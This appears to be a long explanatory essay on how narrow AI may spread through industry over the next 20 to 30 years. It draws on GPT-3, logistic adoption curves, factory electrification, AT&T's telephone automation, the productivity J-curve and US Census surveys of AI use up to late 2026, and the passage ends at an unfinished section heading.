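# How far narrow AI may spread through industry in 20 to 30 years, and which institutions will shape it

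## What is being forecast, and what counts as adoption?

Narrow AI is software that does a limited range of tasks and cannot stand in for a person across most work. Programs that read mammograms or flag suspicious card payments are examples. How far such systems will spread through industry and public services over the next 20 to 30 years depends partly on what the software can do and partly on rules about who may operate it, who pays for it and who is liable when it fails. The release of GPT-3 in 2020 changed the question, because its one skill, continuing a text, proved useful for many kinds of work.

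### GPT-3 as released in 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. The American company OpenAI trained it to predict each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of text from web pages, books and Wikipedia. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That was ten times as many as any earlier model of comparable design.

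Before GPT-3, a firm that wanted a language model to sort complaints or translate manuals usually had to collect thousands of labelled examples and retrain the model on them. With GPT-3, a user could instead type an instruction and a few worked examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues, and leave the last example unfinished. If the prompt contains several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence, the most likely continuation is that sentence in French. The examples do not change the model's weights. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens (roughly three pages) that the model could process at once.

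GPT-3 could do an unusual range of tasks this way. It answered 65% of a set of analogy questions from the old American college entrance exam correctly, while the average applicant scored 57%. When Brown and colleagues asked people to identify which short news articles a machine had written, they were right about GPT-3's articles 52% of the time, barely better than chance. *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* (Lynch, 2021) summarises a Stanford workshop where researchers agreed that GPT-3 was "edging closer" to general intelligence than most AI systems of the day.

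GPT-3 was still a long way from being able to replace a person across most work. It worked only with text and could not see or act. Over long passages it repeated and contradicted itself. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another. It got every two-digit addition right, but only 80% of three-digit ones and about a quarter of four-digit ones, which is too inaccurate for accounting. Gwern, an independent writer who was far more impressed than most, still called it "an idiot savant of text" in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. GPT-3 was therefore narrow by the definition above, but broad in that it could do many tasks that had each needed a separate system.

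On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened an API that let firms use GPT-3 without receiving a copy of the model (OpenAI, 2020). A customer's software sent text over the internet and got a continuation back. Access began as a private trial, and OpenAI reviewed every proposed application before it could go live. Paid plans started in October at $100 a month for 2 million tokens, or about three cents a page, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API*. In September 2020, OpenAI separately licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. OpenAI removed the API's waiting list in November 2021, as The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* recounts. Later models, including OpenAI's *davinci-002*, replaced GPT-3.

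### Four stages from laboratory to economy

Developing a new model, building a product on it and changing a workplace to use it are different events, and they can happen decades apart. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses four terms to distinguish them. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products and applications that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision by one person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises, and it may require changes in how firms organise themselves, social norms and law.

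GPT-3's first year shows how much the choice of stage matters. Nine months after the interface opened, developers had more than 300 applications running on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). One company, Viable, summarised customer complaints for other businesses; another, Algolia, built a search tool for publishers and help desks. This was fast innovation, but the number of applications doesn't show how many firms bought the products or whether any of them reorganised a department as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that diffusion will take decades, as it did with electricity, but one can accept their four terms without accepting that prediction.

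The comparison with electricity rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use and that prompts further inventions in them. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) argued that language models fit this description. It concentrated on whether their effects would reach most kinds of work, which was the easiest criterion to check so early.

### Exposure, breadth and intensity

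"GPTs are GPTs" measured exposure, the share of tasks that a technology could technically help with or perform, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The paper counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time it takes a person, at equal quality. Human raters and GPT-4 rated the tasks of American occupations by this standard. About 15% of tasks were exposed with the model alone, and between 47% and 56% with additional software, so most of the exposure depended on products that developers would still have to build.

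Eloundou and colleagues did not predict whether or when anyone would use the technology for those tasks, and they acknowledged that their raters knew more about language models than about the occupations. Later evidence supports their caution. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of American workers which of their tasks they used AI for, and compared the answers with several published exposure scores. Depending on the score, exposure explained 5% to 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical jobs in particular had high exposure relative to their use of AI, and they suggest that compliance, data privacy and modest technical skills may limit use.

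Actual use can be measured by breadth, the share of firms or workers that use a technology at all, and by intensity, the share of working hours or tasks in which they use it. Suppose an insurance office has 200 employees who each work 40 hours a week, or 8,000 hours in total. Last week, 60 of them used the office's AI writing assistant, for an average of 2 hours and 40 minutes each. In a survey of firms, the managing director would say the office uses AI, and its adoption rate would be 100%. In a survey of workers, 60 of the 200 would say they use it, and the rate would be 30%. Measured by hours, the rate would be 2%, because staff used the assistant for 160 of the 8,000 hours. All three figures are correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as the office's "AI adoption".

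The gap between measures of adoption widens when they cover many firms. If a town has one office of 200 workers that uses AI and nine shops of five workers each that don't, only one firm in ten has adopted AI, but 82% of workers (200 of 245) work for an adopting firm. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three US surveys from late 2025, which found that 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the workforce belonged to firms that had adopted some form of AI. Allen attributes the gaps mainly to the unit each survey counts and the mix of large and small firms in its sample. The wording of the question also matters. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function. That change alone raised the reported rate, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI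 Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains.

For present economic effects, intensity is usually the better guide. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Breadth may be the better early signal, though. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, which is consistent with people learning the tool for one obvious purpose and then using it for others. Hours of use also miss work that AI does unattended. If the insurance office installed a system that settled simple claims overnight, the hours that staff spent using AI would not rise, even though AI would be doing much more of the work. For such systems, the share of tasks is the better measure.

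### The logistic curve

Whichever measure one picks, its path over time often looks like a stretched S. The economist Zvi Griliches made this shape a standard tool in a study of American farmers' switch to hybrid seed corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a curve to each state and crop district, and so reduced the differences between them to three numbers, which Griliches (1960) described as the origin, slope and ceiling of the process. In a common modern notation the curve is

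a(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here a(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, and exp is the exponential function. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. t0 is the midpoint, the date when adoption reaches half of K. r is the growth rate, which sets how steep the curve is; early on, adoption grows by a factor of about exp(r) each year.

One justification for the shape comes from the study of epidemics. In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, Sutch (2008) credits the economist Edwin Mansfield with suggesting that a non-user's chance of switching rises with the number of users nearby. The yearly increase in adoption is then r × a × (1 − a/K). It is small at first because there are few users to imitate, and at the end because few non-users remain.

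As an example, suppose K = 60%, r = 0.3 per year and t0 = 2035, all invented figures. In 2025, ten years before the midpoint, the exponent is 0.3 × 10 = 3, exp(3) is about 20.1, and adoption is 60/21.1, or 2.8%. In 2035 adoption is 30%, half of K, because 2035 is the midpoint. In 2045 the exponent is −3, exp(−3) is about 0.05, and adoption is 60/1.05, or 57%.

Two other curves have the same growth rate as that one but ceilings of 30% and 90%. Their midpoints, 2032.7 and 2036.4, make all three curves start at almost the same level.

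| Year | Adoption if K = 30% | Adoption if K = 60% | Adoption if K = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.65% | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| 2025 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 2030 | 9.3% | 10.9% | 11.7% |
| 2040 | 27.0% | 49.1% | 67.4% |
| 2050 | 29.8% | 59.3% | 88.5% |

An analyst in 2025 who had only the first two rows could estimate r quite well. Adoption grows by a factor of 4.2 to 4.4 in five years, which implies a growth rate of about 0.29 in every column, close to the true 0.3. The same analyst could learn almost nothing about K, because the difference between 2.7% and 2.9% is too small to detect in an ordinary survey. Adoption grows each year in proportion r × (1 − a/K), so the ceiling affects growth only through the fraction a/K. While that fraction is a few percent, the growth rate is almost exactly r. By 2050, however, the curves differ by a factor of three.

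Even this assumes that the ceiling, K, is fixed. In *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, Knudson (1991) found that a model fit the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the United States better when it allowed the ceiling to move, the technology to change and farmers to stop using it. AI systems change far faster than wheat varieties, so a fixed K is a riskier assumption for them.

An S-curve can fit adoption data well without revealing why people adopt. The curve for hybrid corn, for example, is compatible with two different explanations. Griliches held that hybrid corn was plainly superior and that farmers needed time to notice. Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, used later data and better methods to reassess how far profitability explained the differences between states. Sutch re-examined field trials and disputed that hybrid seed had a clear economic advantage in 1936.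 He attributed early adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose secretary, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company. He attributed later adoption to droughts, which the new seed survived better.

### Institutional arrangements

Early data show little about the ceiling on adoption, so forecasters have to estimate it from other evidence, much of which concerns institutional arrangements. These are the standing rules and organisations that determine who may use a system, who pays for it, who is responsible for its errors and who shares the gains.

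All four arose with GPT-3 within months. OpenAI decided who might use it by asking how open-ended and risky each application was and who its end users would be. It also cut off uses such as spam and harassment. Customers paid by the token. Participants in the Stanford workshop asked who should answer for harm from poor performance or misuse and, by Lynch's account, offered a range of ideas but reached no settled answer. If the writing assistant saves the insurance office 50 hours of work a week, the owners may keep the savings as profit or pass them on in lower premiums, and the staff may get shorter hours, better pay or redundancy notices. The outcome affects whether the staff welcome or resist the next system.

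Such rules affect different parameters of the curve. A requirement that a licensed professional sign every decision can keep K low for unattended systems, however good they become. A long approval procedure moves t0 later. A public insurer that starts paying for a service can raise r. These effects may not appear in the first few years of data, particularly if legislators have not yet written the rule.

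### Why 20 to 30 years

A forecast of 20 to 30 years reaches 2040–2050 if counted from GPT-3's release, and 2046–2056 if counted from the end of 2026. For comparison, Sutch reports that hybrid corn went from 0.1% of American corn acreage in 1933 to 96.3% in 1960, a pace Griliches considered remarkably rapid. If adoption follows a logistic curve with annual growth rate r, it takes about 4.4/r years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, so a rise that takes 20 to 30 years implies an r between roughly 0.15 and 0.22.

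The span is also long enough for equipment, workforces and laws to change. Much industrial machinery, along with trains and building systems, stays in service for decades, but a firm that would never scrap a working production line to make room for AI may well design the next line around it. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly distributed, five-eighths of the workforce will retire within 25 years, and their replacements will have trained with AI tools from the start. Legislatures are slow to revise the law on licensing, liability and employment, and courts take further years to settle what a new statute means, but much of this law will have changed at least once in 25 years. A forecast to 2050 therefore has to include a guess about equipment, staff and law, which a five-year forecast can treat as fixed.

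## How long did earlier technologies take to spread, and why so long?

Electric motors first drove machinery in an American factory in about 1883, but they did not supply half of factory power until about 1919. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local switchboard operators in 1978. Both changes took longer than the 20 to 30 years over which forecasters now try to predict AI's spread. In both cases, the machinery worked well long before most of its eventual users had it, so slow engineering explains only part of the delay.

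### Electric motors in American factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) that electricity had been just as slow to show up in those statistics. (A dynamo is a generator.) He defended the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000).

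Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station in New York, the first commercial power station in the United States, began supplying customers on 4 September 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. The table below shows how electricity spread in factories from 1889. Each figure is the horsepower of factory motors, from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, divided by the total capacity for driving machinery, from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

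| Year | Electric motors (thousand horsepower) | Share of all factory drive | Share of motor capacity running on purchased power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 15 | 0.3% | no figure |
| 1899 | 475 | 4.8% | 37% |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 53% | 57% |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 78% | 64% |

Assuming a ceiling of 100%, electricity's shares in 1899 and 1929 imply a logistic growth rate of about 0.14 a year, at which going from 10% to 90% takes about 31 years. Electricity reached 10% shortly before 1904, some 20 years after the first power station.

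The layout of a steam-powered factory explains much of the delay. One engine turned a metal "line shaft" that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were working, and this alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

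At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor belted to the same shaft. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way in a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut. The arrangement let the mill use water power from a dam upriver, but it changed nothing on the factory floor.

It also saved little money. Energy for driving machinery usually made up 0.5% to 3% of production costs. Some owners went further and used "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Devine reports that this typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. Even at the top of both ranges, the fuel savings lowered production costs by only 0.75%.

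The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Once the shafts were gone, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could travel overhead. Factories could be lighter and single-storey because their roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Manufacturers who spoke at engineering meetings were probably the satisfied ones, so Crocker's figure may be too high, but it is many times the saving on fuel.

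Unit drive was still a hard choice for the owner of a working factory. Each motor had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines, and group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing plants that still worked was unprofitable. Owners got the full benefit when they built new factories, which many did only in the investment boom of the 1920s. One shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven line shaft until 1962.

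Cheap power also mattered, and it depended partly on politics. According to David and Wright, state regulation of utilities largely replaced regulation by town governments, which helped holding companies raise capital for regional networks. The real price customers paid for power fell substantially after 1914–1917. As a result, most factory motors ran on purchased power by 1919, whereas in 1909 most had run on electricity the factory generated itself (see table).

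Productivity growth did not speed up until the 1920s. For about three decades before then, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output per combined unit of labour and capital) had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. David found that the surge was strongly associated with unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor. But mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise their factories. David and Wright credit the surge to unit drive and the change in the labour market together. This is good evidence that reorganisation mattered, but it does not show how large a productivity gain to expect from a new technology alone.

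### Adoption lags in 166 countries

One technology in one rich country is a narrow basis for a forecast. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the past two centuries. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given country. The technologies cover transport, telecommunications, computing, health care, steel and electricity.

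Nobody recorded the year in which each of these technologies reached each country, so Comin and Hobijn infer it from the shape of later growth. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), sets out the model. A technology is a stream of versions, each a little more productive than the last. Adopting a version has a fixed cost, and the country therefore waits D years after a version appears before using it. D is the adoption lag. The productivity that the technology brings to the country is then proportional to

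exp(γx) × [1 − exp(−γx/(μ − 1))]^(μ − 1)

Here x is the number of years since the technology's first version arrived in the country, γ is the rate at which successive versions improve, and μ measures how much the economy gains from having many versions in use.

The term exp(γx) grows at a constant rate, so its growth can't be used to date the technology's arrival. The bracket grows quickly at first and then flattens, because the tenth version adds more variety than the hundredth. If γ/(μ − 1) is 0.05, an invented figure, the bracket rises by 61% between the 10th and 20th years after arrival, but by only 3.5% between the 50th and 60th. A sharp bend in the data therefore suggests that the technology arrived recently, and a nearly straight path that it arrived long ago. Comin and Hobijn allow for growth in the country's overall demand, then use the bend to work out x, and from x the lag.

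The average adoption lag was 45 years, compared with 47 in the draft, which reported a standard deviation of 39 years. In the draft, differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation and differences between countries only 18%, so the lag depended more on the technology than on the country. Newer technologies arrived faster than older ones throughout the two centuries, an acceleration that began long before computers. The periods of very rapid growth in Japan and later in the East Asian "Tigers" coincided with large cuts in their adoption lags.

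The 45-year average should not be applied directly to AI, because it includes many poor countries and measures only the time until a technology arrives, which may be long before most firms use it. By that definition, the lag for GPT-3 in the United States was close to zero. The figures may also be biased in favor of newer or successful technologies. A technology invented 30 years before the data end cannot show a 50-year lag, which may exaggerate how much lags have shortened, and a list of major technologies leaves out inventions that never spread.

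Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that adoption lags in poor countries had converged with those in rich ones, while long-run rates of use had diverged. They compare countries' diffusion curves, where a curve further to the right indicates later arrival and a lower curve indicates less intensive use. The estimates in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) cover 25 technologies in 139 countries and link low intensity to barriers to adoption and to distortions in particular sectors. If AI follows the same pattern, the date on which a country's firms can first buy it will be a poor predictor of how much they use it.

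### Telephone switching at AT&T

AT&T took decades to install a machine it already owned, and differences between countries cannot explain a delay within a single company. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied AT&T in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* because the usual explanations for slow adoption did not apply to it. The company was the largest American employer in the 1920s, had access to capital, and made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric.

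In a manual telephone exchange, operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator, a competitor's wife, was redirecting his calls. He offered it to AT&T's Bell System, which did not reply, according to the Richmond Fed. Bell's managers believed that operators gave customers flexibility and attention that a machine could not match.

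AT&T's trials of automatic switching in the early 1900s produced no material savings over manual service. The company tested the technology almost continuously from 1907, and in 1917 it recommended automatic switches to its regional companies for large cities, expecting them to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80%. Its first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32% of the Bell System by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and reached the last place, Santa Catalina Island in California, on 4 June 1978. AT&T took 30 years to start using the invention, 21 years to bring it to 60% of the system, and 38 more to finish.

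Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the late start to how many other activities depended on operators. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets, looked up numbers, and helped callers who had trouble getting through. Replacing operators meant finding another way to do each of these jobs. It also required new wiring, sometimes a new building, and mechanics to maintain the switches. Customers needed new telephones and directories, and they had to learn to dial, which some resented. Costs shifted from wages to equipment, but AT&T could not change its prices without regulators' approval.

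Telephone numbers themselves were an obstacle to dial service. In large cities a caller asked the operator for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and nobody could dial a name on a wheel of ten numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that dial service might not have been feasible without this small change.

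These problems were mostly solved by the 1920s, so they cannot account for the five decades that followed. The Depression and the Second World War slowed installation, but Feigenbaum and Gross judge both too short to explain the delay. They attribute it to the economics of small exchanges. Among n subscribers there are n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so an exchange area with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion, while a town with 500 has fewer than 125,000. Manual switching became disproportionately harder as subscribers were added, so automation saved a great deal in Chicago but very little in a village. AT&T therefore automated its smaller exchanges only once the equipment improved or the town grew.

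AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so it may have lacked the incentive to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation in practice rewarded investment in equipment, since AT&T could use it to justify higher rates. This partly answers the objection, but AT&T still had little to fear from a rival with better service, and a competitive industry might have automated sooner. Some independent telephone companies did install Strowger's switch early, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard overnight.

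### The productivity J-curve

In both histories, for a time, firms paid for changes that had not yet produced anything they could sell. In "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use this delay to explain why measured productivity first falls or stalls after a firm adopts a general-purpose technology and rises later, tracing a J.

The theory depends on complementary investment, which is the spending on redesigned processes, training and data that a technology needs before it yields a return. A factory's accountants record a new robot as an asset, but if its engineers spend six months reorganising production around the robot, the accounts usually show only their wages. The factory has produced something valuable that appears in neither its recorded output nor its recorded capital.

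For example, a factory uses labour and equipment that cost $100 million a year to make goods worth $100 million. In year 1 it buys an AI planning system for a negligible price and diverts a tenth of its labour and equipment to cleaning data, retraining staff and redesigning schedules. That work creates an unrecorded asset worth $10 million. The factory diverts a tenth again in year 2 and a twentieth in year 3, then stops. Each $10 million of the asset adds $2 million a year to output from the following year, and for simplicity the asset never wears out.

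| Year | Goods made ($ million) | Unrecorded investment ($ million) | Yearly contribution of the asset ($ million) | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 92 | 10 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 99 | 5 | 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 105 | 0 | 5 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity is the value of the goods divided by the $100 million of labour and equipment. True productivity also includes the unrecorded investment in output and the asset's contribution in inputs. In year 2 that gives (92 + 10) / (100 + 2), or exactly 1. The factory made an ordinary investment and earned an ordinary return on it. A statistician without the third and fourth columns would report a 10% fall in productivity followed by a 17% rise. If the AI system also raised true productivity, that gain would be additional.

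The same accounting works for growth rates. For small changes, the error is

measured growth − true growth = θ × (gU − gX) − s × (gI − gY)

Here s is unrecorded investment as a share of true output, and θ is the unrecorded asset's share of true inputs. The growth rates are gI for unrecorded investment, gY for recorded output, gU for the stock of the unrecorded asset and gX for recorded inputs. Early on, firms increase unrecorded investment much faster than output, while the asset is still so small that θ is close to zero. The second term therefore dominates, and measured growth is too low. Later the investment levels off while the asset is large and still growing, so measured growth is too high. If everything eventually grows at the same rate, the error disappears.

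An early slump alone is no evidence that gains will follow, because a firm that spends two years on an AI project that fails will also show one. David made a similar point about computers, warning that firms may put resources into approaches they later abandon. Distinguishing a slump that precedes gains from one caused by a failed project requires data on the same firms over several years.

### AI in American factories, 2017 to 2021

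McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) had such data for *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They worked with the US Census Bureau on two surveys of manufacturers, covering 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to official records on tens of thousands of businesses over nearly a decade. The surveys defined AI as a machine-based system that perceives and learns about its environment and then makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. One of their examples is a camera system that learns to spot defects in finished products. This was narrow AI from before chatbots, so it is close to what the long-range forecasts cover.

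Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. McElheran and colleagues combined the survey answers into an index of AI use and compared plants, holding many of their other characteristics constant. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. This comparison can mislead because plants that choose AI may differ from the rest in ways that surveys don't record. They therefore also used an instrumental variable, a technique that isolates the part of adoption that depends on an outside factor, in this case whether a shortage of AI expertise had hindered adoption at the plant. They estimated a loss of roughly 44% with this method.

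The 44% loss applies to marginal adopters, the businesses that took up AI only because a lack of expertise did not stop them, so it should not be read as the loss at a typical factory. The estimate excludes digitally advanced plants that would have adopted AI anyway, and McElheran and colleagues expect those plants to fare much better. The researchers also found that plants without AI had about 40% higher labour productivity if they belonged to a firm that used AI elsewhere. If that effect is real, the loss to a whole firm is smaller than the loss at the plant that installs the system.

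Over the following years, early adopters grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with roughly 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years, while manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. These averages cover only businesses that survived. Because the surveys did not record the year of adoption, McElheran and colleagues could not determine how long the dip lasted or when the gains made up for it.

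Older plants accounted for much of the loss, and about half of their loss came from giving up management practices that had worked. Many American factories use versions of Toyota's "lean" system, keeping stocks low and responding to orders as they arrive. Predictive AI is more useful to a factory that forecasts demand and produces for stock. Adopters' inventories of half-finished goods rose, which is consistent with the new system disrupting the old routine. Young firms had fewer routines to disrupt, and start-ups with growth-oriented strategies did particularly well.

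These results support the J shape but only part of the accounting theory. In the worked example, the loss exists only on paper, because the accountants don't count an asset the factory is building. McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses mainly to real disruption, in which profits fell and plants cut staff and bought robots. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran told MIT Sloan in *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*.

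### Software on devices that people already own

One objection to these comparisons is that AI is mostly software. A firm can start using it immediately on computers it already has, whereas the owner of a steam-powered mill had to buy motors and perhaps put up a new building to switch to electricity.

David met an early form of this objection in the 1990s, when critics told him that computers were spreading much faster than electricity had. By one measure they were, since computers went from about 0.5% of the services of business equipment in 1979 to nearly 38% in 1997, while factory electrification took 25 years to make a similar rise. David answered that the computer figures included improvements in quality, while the electrical figures only added up horsepower. He preferred to measure the capacity of the motors that drove machines on the factory floor. Relative to all factory power, that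 capacity grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, almost the same as the 26.4% for computers between 1979 and 1997. The match is weaker than it looks, because David extrapolated the computer series after 1992, and he warned that such resemblances may be coincidence. Still, it undermines the assumption that digital technology always spreads faster.

David's reply does not settle the matter for software, because computers were also machines that somebody had to buy and install. Software that runs on existing devices avoids several of the old delays. A law firm can try a language model without waiting for its building to wear out, and a village office can use the same model as a bank in New York on the day of release. The arrival lag between countries, which Comin and Hobijn put at decades, can shrink to days where the supplier and the government allow access. Factories benefit less, because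 AI that moves physical goods still needs cameras and robots.

Most of the work that delayed AT&T would remain, however. An insurance office that installs a system to settle simple claims overnight still has to decide which claims count as simple, connect the system to the payment records, give customers a way to appeal, and find another way to notice the suspicious claims that experienced clerks used to catch in passing. Delivering the software over the internet makes none of this easier, although AI tools may speed up some of it, such as writing the code that connects two databases.

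Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a hospital example of what can happen when an organisation skips such work. The American company Epic supplied hospitals with software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor had usually recognised the problem. Finding out whether the software worked took much longer than installing it.

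Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the speed of diffusion depends on people's use of software rather than its availability. They doubt that generative AI's quick uptake compared with the personal computer proves much, because computers cost much more and many people use chatbots only lightly. Their argument is persuasive for tasks closely tied to many others, but they extend it to nearly the whole economy, and the historical record is more mixed.

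Some technologies spread quickly because they replaced one thing while everything around it stayed the same. Feigenbaum and Gross cite hybrid corn, which farmers could plant without changing how they farmed, and vaccines and antibiotics, which did not require medical practice to be reorganised. They class fraud detection in card payments as an AI application of this kind, because the bank swaps one scoring program for another and the payment goes through as before. The objection is right for such uses, and 20 years may be far more than enough for them to spread.

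Firms tend to adopt a technology first where it requires the least reorganisation. David observed this with personal computers in the 1980s and 1990s, and noted that many of the resulting improvements in service never appeared in the output statistics. A survey at that stage would have found computers on most desks but little change in how companies ran. AI that arrives as software can be expected to reach the same stage sooner, with many firms using it, but not intensively.

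The length of the second stage may depend more on new firms than on existing ones. The full gains from electricity came largely in new factories, and young manufacturers got more from AI than old ones. A new insurer can design its claims process around AI from the start, and it needs far less capital than a manufacturer needed to build a single-storey factory in 1920. But it still needs a licence and customers willing to leave their old insurer.

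## How widely do businesses use AI at the end of 2026?

In early October 2026, 24.6% of American firms were using AI in some part of their business, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to a survey that the US Census Bureau sends out every two weeks. Surveys of executives and of workers give much higher numbers, largely because they count different things and ask different questions. The three surveys also cover different systems. The main Census question covers narrow systems and general chatbots together, while the worker survey asks only about generative AI. The executive survey covers all AI but also reports uses such as text generation separately.

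### The fortnightly Census survey

The Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year, leaving out farms and businesses without employees, and splits it into six panels. A different panel gets the questionnaire every two weeks, so each business gets it every 12 weeks. Only about one in ten replied in the winter of 2025–26, but that was still some 117,000 businesses (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026).

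The Bureau has changed the wording of its AI question twice. The table takes its early figures from *AI and Employment* by the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) and its later figures from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied.

| Did the business use... | First result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% (September 2023) | about 10% (autumn 2025) |
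| AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% (mid-November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2% (mid-October 2026) | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |

Under the oldest wording, a furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. The broader question made the most difference in manufacturing, where Allen reports that it raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, which implies a rise from about 5% to about 12%. So most manufacturers who now answer yes would have answered no before, presumably because they use AI in the office and not on the production line.

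The latest wording follows a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traced the change to questionnaires sent from 19 October. The new question includes a note that the term used to be "Artificial Intelligence or AI", along with new examples, such as computer vision for quality control. Reported use fell by 0.4 points in the first survey with this wording and rose by 0.8 in the next. Movements of that size are ordinary, since the rate fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026 with no change in wording. Two results are too few to rule out a small effect, so the early October figure, which predates the new wording, is the safer end point for a comparison.

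Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October and found that AI was used by 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees, 27.9% of those with 50 to 99, and 21.1% of those with five to nine. A big firm has more departments that might use AI, and it can spread the fixed costs over more work. Firms with one to four employees are slightly ahead of the next sizes up, at 23.3%. They matter most to the national rate, because 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees and the Bureau counts each firm once.

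The differences between industries are about as wide. In spring 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector (including software and publishing) used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

### What the firms use it for

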